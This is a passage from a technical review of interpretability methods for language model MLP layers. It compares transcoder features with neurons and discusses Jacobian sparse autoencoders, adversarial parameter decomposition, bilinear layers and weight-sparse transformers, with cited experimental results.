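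The measure favours neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron. Suppose that $m$ neurons are equally active, with orthonormal read directions $e_i$ and orthonormal write directions $d_i$. Their Jacobian is $\sum_i d_i e_i^{\top}$, while a single feature that merges them has the Jacobian $(\sum_i d_i)(\sum_i e_i)^{\top}$. The cosine between these is $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a feature that merges four neurons scores 0.5 and one that merges a hundred scores 0.1, even if those neurons always act together on ordinary text.

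The low score means that the other features respond wrongly when something disturbs the usual pattern, as in Olah's toy model, where one feature took the place of three separate units. The patterns themselves may still be real.

#### Which features come back with a new random seed?

A feature that depends on the random initialization is unlikely to describe the model. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Paulo and Belrose had shown that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn mostly different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They called a feature stable if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding vector of the first.

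| Features in the dictionary | Stable features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Quadrupling the dictionary from 256,000 to a million features added only 1,600 stable features, for a total of 22,000. This is close to the number of sign-split neurons in the layer, 20,480, but the stable features and the neurons are not the same set. Neuron features make up 78% of the stable features in the smallest dictionary and just under half in the largest.

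With JumpReLU, the overlap is much smaller. A transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 stable ones, of which at most 13,000 were neuron features. So at least 54,000 features reappeared with a new seed but didn't match any neuron. These features are the strongest reason to doubt that neurons account for everything a transcoder reliably learns, but the researchers didn't investigate what the features respond to.

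Some of the instability comes from the training method. In the TopK transcoders, features that don't match neurons stayed close to their random starting directions (median cosine 0.48), while most active features in the JumpReLU transcoder moved much further. When a TopK transcoder's encoder vectors started near neuron directions, 92% of its features ended with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. Both versions reached the same loss, so training seems to leave many encoder directions undetermined.

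Recovering neurons is also hard for a network that could copy them exactly. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a gated MLP layer to imitate one in Gemma 3 4B, using the same activation function and number of neurons. The trained layer explained 97.7% of the variance in the original layer's output, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match scoring above 0.7.

#### Addition

The researchers also tested whether neuron features matter to the model's answers. Feucht and colleagues had earlier traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. As the numbers increase, these neurons' activations rise and fall with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. This fits the idea that the model adds positions on a clock. Setting these neurons to zero reduces accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%.

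In a transcoder with 131,000 features, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same small set of output directions as the 28 neurons. They subtracted the features' contributions from the MLP's output:

| Features removed | Accuracy at addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| 63 features whose decoders closely match a neuron | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Removing the other 24 features alone had no noticeable effect, and the researchers consider them by-products of incomplete training. But accuracy fell by 19 points without the 63 and by 64 without all 87, so the 24 do have an effect when the 63 are missing. They may partly duplicate the 63, so that the model can still add when one group is removed but not when both are.

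### What do learned units add?

Transcoders reproduce the MLP's output much better than a few dozen neurons do. On Gemma 3 4B, the error from keeping only the most active neurons is larger than the variance of the output, so always predicting the mean output would be more accurate. A likely cause of this large error is the normalisation that Gemma 3 applies after its MLP layers.

The neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders only with the linear correction that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained. If $W$ is the trained map and $A(x)$ the set of neurons kept on input $x$, the corrected output (without its bias) is

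$$\hat{y} = W \sum_{h \in A(x)} z^{\ast}_h\, d_h = \sum_{h \in A(x)} z^{\ast}_h\,(W d_h).$$

The original neurons still determine when and how strongly each unit activates, but the direction each unit writes, $W d_h$, is learned. The researchers also trained $W$ partly to reduce the KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons did better. Extra training for the same purpose also helped the GPT-2 skip transcoders, so a fair comparison would include that training for transcoders too.

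#### Two-word phrases

Learned features are clearly better than neurons at representing specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each phrase, they chose the feature or neuron in the first six layers that best distinguished texts containing the phrase from texts containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated this unit contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of phrases when they used transcoder features, and for none when they used neurons.

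This advantage depends on the transcoder's design. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a nested Matryoshka transcoder, 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 0.6% for neurons.

Neurons contain the information needed for classification. A simple classifier using eight neurons per phrase scored at least 0.98 in every Gemma layer tested, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a more varied set of 113 classification tasks, single neurons did slightly better than single transcoder features in all eight models. These scores show that some unit correlates with a concept, but not that the unit responds to that concept more than to anything else.

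#### Weaker activations

Looking only at the texts that activate a neuron most also makes neurons seem more readable than they are. In another test, a language model saw ten texts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to decide which of the two a new text activated. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. Neuron features may avoid part of this problem because they are active only about a third as often as the neurons they copy.

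One example shows how a transcoder can separate the meanings. When Gemma 3 4B is asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 activate. The first responds to "red" and "transparent", the second to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red" or "ted". A TopK transcoder had features whose strongest examples contained only "red". One of these features had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to a weighted sum of four neurons' decoder vectors, compared with 0.73 to the closest single neuron's. The transcoder had learned a combination of neurons that was easier to understand than any of those neurons alone, though we can't judge from one case how common this is.

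### Mixture-of-experts models

The case for training a dictionary is weaker in models that already have very many neurons. Each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts, eight of which are active on each token, plus one that is always active. These 257 experts have 131,584 neurons in total. Splitting each neuron in two by sign gives about as many units as a typical transcoder has features.

Having more neurons seems to let each one respond to a narrower range of inputs. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, another mixture-of-experts model, the phrase test succeeded for 20.1% of phrases using neurons from the experts that switch on and off, compared with almost none in the smaller dense models. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a transcoder on one layer of the Qwen model, and its features matched only 25.6% of the neurons. They recommend against transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which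 in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. These experiments are preliminary and cover only a few layers.

### Does each neuron have one main job?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, makes a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from 15 October 2026. The newsletter thezvi quotes his estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the two signs of each neuron) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, apart from minor side meanings close to it. He found two related jobs for about 7% and can't yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

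Cammarata argues that researchers mistook related meanings for unrelated ones. Superposition would put unrelated concepts on the same neuron because they rarely occur together. He thinks neurons usually gain new meanings by generalising instead. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, the results contained words with "pr".

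He also reinterprets a famous image-model neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. The neuron also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. These responses are better evidence than the label alone, because his description accounts for them and "cats and cars" does not.

#### How he measured it

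In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. As thezvi points out, this is not directly comparable with the 90% figure, which comes from a different model. Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

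A sample of 500 gives the figure a margin of error of about four percentage points. The definition of a single meaning is a more serious source of uncertainty. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the definition too loose and still finds several of the examples polysemantic. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

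A person who looks hard enough might find a common theme in almost any set of texts. To check for this, researchers could mix the strongest examples of two randomly chosen neurons and ask the same interpreters for the combination's main job, without telling them that the examples were mixed. If the interpreters often found one, the 90% figure would mean little. The interpreters could also use their descriptions to predict new activations over each neuron's whole range. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test over the whole range, neurons did worse than transcoder features.

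Nanda also doubts that understanding single neurons would give a complete picture, the Hindustan Times reports. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a harmful plan when active together with a neuron for something else. The two-word phrases show the same difficulty, since small groups of neurons identified phrases that no single neuron represented clearly.

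## Can sparsity be placed in the weights, or built in when the model is trained?

When a model represents a phrase only through several neurons together, a list of active neurons explains little unless we know how they connect to the rest of the model. These connections are hard to follow in a dense model because every neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. Some researchers therefore leave the hidden units dense and look for sparsity in the links between features or in the weights. Jacobian SAEs and parameter decomposition do this for models that are already trained. Other designs build a more readable structure into a new model.

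### Fewer links between features

A pair of SAEs, one on an MLP layer's input and one on its output, describes what enters and leaves the layer, but each output feature may depend on every active input feature. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the two SAEs together and penalise the links between their features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{K^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|.$$

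The link $J_{ij}$ measures how much output feature $i$ changes when input feature $j$ changes slightly. Both SAEs use TopK, so they need no other sparsity penalty. The original MLP stays in place between them.

The penalty favours features that match the layer's own computation. For example, a two-dimensional layer might return its input unchanged and have output features along the two axes. If the input features also lie along the axes, there are two links of strength 1, and the sum in the penalty is 2. If the input features lie at 45 degrees to the axes, each affects both output features, so there are four links of strength 0.71, and the sum is 2.83.

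#### Calculating the links

With 32,000 features on each side, there are about a billion possible links on every token. But TopK leaves only $K$ features active in each SAE, so at most $K^2$ links can be nonzero, or 1,024 when $K = 32$. For a plain MLP layer, the chain rule gives each of them directly:

$$J_{ij} = \sum_h (e^{\mathrm{out}}_i \cdot d^{\ast}_h)\; \varphi'(e^{\ast}_h \cdot \hat{x})\; (e^{\ast}_h \cdot d^{\mathrm{in}}_j).$$

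Here $d^{\mathrm{in}}_j$ is the input feature's decoder vector, $e^{\mathrm{out}}_i$ is the output feature's encoder vector, and $h$ runs over the original neurons. Each term is the product of the input feature's effect on one neuron, the slope of that neuron's activation function, and the neuron's effect on the output feature. Calculating all the links takes three matrix multiplications and a few simpler operations. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two.

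The formula assumes that each neuron computes one linear projection of its input. A gated neuron computes two, so the formula would need a second term for each neuron. Farnik and colleagues expect this to be fairly easy to add, but their implementation covers only layers without gating.

#### Results on Pythia

On Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large links. Links rarely reach exactly zero, so the researchers counted those above a cutoff such as 0.01. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, reconstructions were only slightly worse than those of ordinary SAEs, and the features were about as interpretable.

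They also trained SAEs on a copy of the model with random weights. The penalty made the links sparser there too, but by much less than in the trained model. The sparse links therefore seem to reflect something the model learned, not only the effect of the penalty.

A slope describes only small changes, so the researchers also lowered input features by 1, a large change when the median activation is 2.5. The link almost exactly predicted the size of the effect in 97.7% of cases. The links still vary from token to token, unlike the fixed weights between transcoder features.

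Jacobian SAEs remove the need for sparse hidden units because they keep the original neurons. But each link combines the effects of thousands of neurons without showing what any of them does individually, and the method covers only one layer at a time.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the weights into parts and find which ones the model needs on each token. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices and a remainder:

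$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each rank-one matrix, or subcomponent, reads its input along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the parts add up exactly to the original weights. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the subcomponents can represent concepts that share dimensions.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on text. A separate network reads its activations and gives each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on each token.
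2. Multiply each subcomponent by $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$, where $r_c$ is a number between 0 and 1.
3. Run the model with these weights and calculate the KL divergence from its original predictions.
4. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the divergence, the total importance and the size of $\Delta$.

A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays fully on. One with importance 0 can be anywhere between off and fully on, and the predictions should stay the same. The remainder always has importance 0. In some runs the numbers $r_c$ are random, and in others an optimiser chooses them to do as much damage as possible. An extra penalty on subcomponents that many tokens need makes training less likely to merge unrelated operations into one subcomponent.

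These conditions rule out some lookup tables. In the earlier example, a transcoder imitated $y = x$ with 360 features around a circle, only one of them active at a time. VPD couldn't use 360 such subcomponents. If VPD marked only one as important, the other 359 would be on at random strengths, and with the remainder switched off, they would make the output about 90 times too long. Dividing every subcomponent by 180 would make their sum correct, but the important one would then produce only 1/180 of the output by itself. Two subcomponents, one for each axis, would solve the problem exactly.

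#### A small language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq's group tested VPD on a four-layer GELU model with 67 million parameters. They split its attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 remained in use after training. Each token needed 205 of these on average. With the other subcomponents partly or fully turned off, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training compute, depending on how the masks were set.

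The importance network is much more powerful than a transcoder's linear encoder. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. It also takes both earlier and later tokens as input. But it only determines which subcomponents can be switched off. When a subcomponent is on, its contribution still depends directly on the model's activations, through $v_c \cdot x$.

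#### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once and compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. At the same sparsity, VPD increased the cross-entropy less than the transcoders did. This held whether they measured sparsity by active units per weight matrix, active units per MLP output or active parameters.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair because VPD was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output. VPD also used about 13 billion training tokens, compared with 500 million for each transcoder.

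As a control, Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the final predictions, using the same KL divergence. In training, each transcoder received either the original model's residual stream or one containing the errors of earlier transcoders, and they tested both versions on both inputs. The table shows the rise in cross-entropy, in nats, for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

| Method | Original inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
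|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| VPD | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer had the best trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The transcoders did as well or better on the kind of input they had trained on, but became much worse on the other kind. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. The transcoders trained on inputs with errors had apparently learned to correct each other's errors instead of imitating their own MLP layers.

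VPD's stability suggests that it follows the original computation more closely, but some of that stability may come from its training, which switches off random parts of random weight matrices and so prepares it for many kinds of altered input. Researchers could test how much this preparation contributes by training transcoders on a mixture of original and altered inputs.

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers raised the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

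The researchers also tested how well the texts that activate each unit fit together, by having a language model try to pick out the one text in a set that didn't activate it. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, as long as importances below 0.1 were ignored.

#### What VPD leaves unexplained

VPD keeps the original GELU neurons, so it doesn't need sparse hidden units or a different activation function. But a subcomponent of the first MLP matrix can affect all 3,072 neurons in the layer, and GELU combines the effects of several subcomponents nonlinearly. For example, if two subcomponents each add 1 to a neuron's pre-activation, raising it from 0 to 2, the neuron's output is 1.95. Each one alone would give 0.84, for a total of 1.68. Bushnaq and colleagues have made only a preliminary study of these interactions.

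The limit on rank applies here too. If we keep only the subcomponents that are important on a given token, an MLP layer with $K$ of them in its second matrix can write in at most $K$ directions on that token, just like a transcoder with $K$ active features. On average, fewer than nine subcomponents per matrix are important on a token. The original layer may well respond in other directions too, but according to VPD those responses hardly affect the model's predictions.

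That conclusion weakens with a longer search for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq's group thinks complete robustness may be undesirable, because an optimiser could exploit many small interference effects that never combine in practice. They don't yet know how much robustness is enough.

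VPD can in principle decompose any existing model, including its attention layers, which attribution graphs usually take as given. The next step is to try it on larger models.

### Sparse activations from the start

Instead of decomposing a finished model, we can train one whose units are easier to read. Elhage and colleagues tried this in 2022 with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which makes the neurons in a layer compete:

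$$\mathrm{SoLU}(u)_h = u_h\,\frac{e^{u_h}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

For the pre-activations (3, 1, −1), SoLU returns (2.60, 0.12, −0.02), whereas GELU returns (3.00, 0.84, −0.16). SoLU shrinks the weaker activations much more than GELU does, but not to zero. According to Korznikov and colleagues, Elhage's group noted that lower activity can hide a neuron's unrelated meanings without removing them.

A TopK limit gives exact zeros and may require only a modest increase in neurons. Korznikov's group fitted a formula to 35 small models trained on children's stories, and estimated from it that reducing the active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss.

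Mixture-of-experts models switch off whole groups of neurons. Most are designed to save computation, and Korznikov and colleagues say that their active units remain polysemantic. Monet and MoE-X are also designed for interpretability. Monet gives each layer 262,144 small experts by combining shared halves. There are 512 choices for each half, so the layer stores only 1,024 halves. MoE-X uses ReLU neurons within its experts and favours experts in which few neurons are active.

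Neither design limits a layer to a few fixed output directions the way a small transcoder does, since an active expert can contain several neurons. But both require a new architecture, so they help interpret only the models built with them. Researchers can instead train a Mixture of Decoders to imitate a layer in an existing model.

### Gated layers without an activation function

Bilinear MLPs make the layer easier to analyse without making its hidden units sparse. They are gated layers without the activation function $\psi$, so each hidden unit is the product of two linear functions of the input, $(g_h \cdot x)(e_h \cdot x)$. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows how to interpret such a layer from its weights.

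First choose an output direction $w$, such as the encoder vector of an SAE feature. The layer's output in that direction is

$$w \cdot y = \sum_h (w \cdot d_h)(g_h \cdot x)(e_h \cdot x) = x^{\top} Q x, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_h (w \cdot d_h)\,(g_h e_h^{\top} + e_h g_h^{\top}).$$

The matrix $Q$ contains the strength of every interaction between two input coordinates. It is symmetric, so we can rewrite the output using its eigenvectors $q_i$, which are at right angles to each other, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

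$$w \cdot y = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot x)^2.$$

This exactly describes the layer's output along $w$. If most of the eigenvalues are close to zero, we can drop their terms and keep a short approximation.

Here is the calculation for a single product, $x_1 x_2$:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_1 x_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2.$$

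If one coordinate is 1 and the other is 0, the two terms are 1/4 and −1/4, so they cancel. If both are 1, the terms are 1 and 0. The layer therefore detects when both are present. This is the same difference of squares that took 20 ReLU units to approximate.

#### A circuit for "not"

Pearce and colleagues found a similar pattern in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. It depends on negation features interacting with features that make negative words more likely, and neither kind has much effect alone.

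The matrix $Q$ for this feature has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as in the example. An approximation using only the two corresponding terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation when the feature was active, and 0.76 when the activation was large.

The researchers chose this circuit as an example, but they also tested many other features in three models with up to 16 layers. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. These correlations again cover only tokens where the feature was active, so they don't show how well the approximation predicts when a feature stays off.

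#### Costs and limits

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU layers. Pearce's group found equal loss for the same training time and slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. Decomposing a bilinear layer's weights also requires no text, although in deep models the output directions usually come from SAEs, which need text for training.

The eigenvectors don't always correspond to single concepts. Because the formula squares each reading, an eigenvector responds equally to an input and its opposite. The eigenvectors of $Q$ must also be at right angles to each other, but the directions for related concepts may not be.

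Following a computation through several layers is even harder. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) points out that the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. A model with 768 dimensions would have about 590,000 eigenvectors for two layers and 450 million for three.

The same paper reports that language models with SiLU gates can be fine-tuned into bilinear ones and reach the loss expected of a model trained as bilinear from the start. This makes the method usable on an existing model but, as with retraining with ReLU, the new weights may not describe the original model.

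### Models in which most weights are zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, make the weights themselves sparse. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with a dense model and gradually lower the number of nonzero weights. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

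With sparse weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many of them. The hidden activations can be much less sparse than in a transcoder. Gao and colleagues' models use GELU and allow about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. They found that sparse weights let them keep more units active without making them polysemantic.

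#### Circuits small enough to draw

The group trained its models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else fixed at its average activation. At the same loss, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in comparable dense models.

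The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quote. Another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the closing quote is single or double.

Another circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting what happens on unusual inputs is stronger evidence for the circuit than good performance on the original task.

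The circuits for the more complex tasks were less clear, because concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things. Fixing the rest of the model at its average has the same drawback here as in the neuron circuits.

#### The cost of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and its interpretability. But the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. Combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts might help, because the model could have more nonzero weights without using all of them on every token.

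Later work has studied individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compared weight-sparse models trained on code and simple stories with dense models, including Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an understandable role, far more than in the dense models. These models are still small, so doubts about scale remain.

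#### Bridges to dense models

Gao's group also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has a linear encoder with AbsTopK and a linear decoder, so it works like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations. During training, they also ran mixtures of the two models, which switch from one to the other through a bridge, and penalised differences between the mixtures' predictions and the dense model's.

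In one test, the researchers found a coordinate in the sparse model that distinguished single from double quotes. They changed its value on a double-quoted string and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, showed a weaker effect.

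The tests covered two hand-picked coordinates in small four-layer models. A bridge could translate these concepts correctly even if the dense model computes them differently from the sparse one, so we would also need to check whether changing the steps that produce each concept has matching effects in both models.
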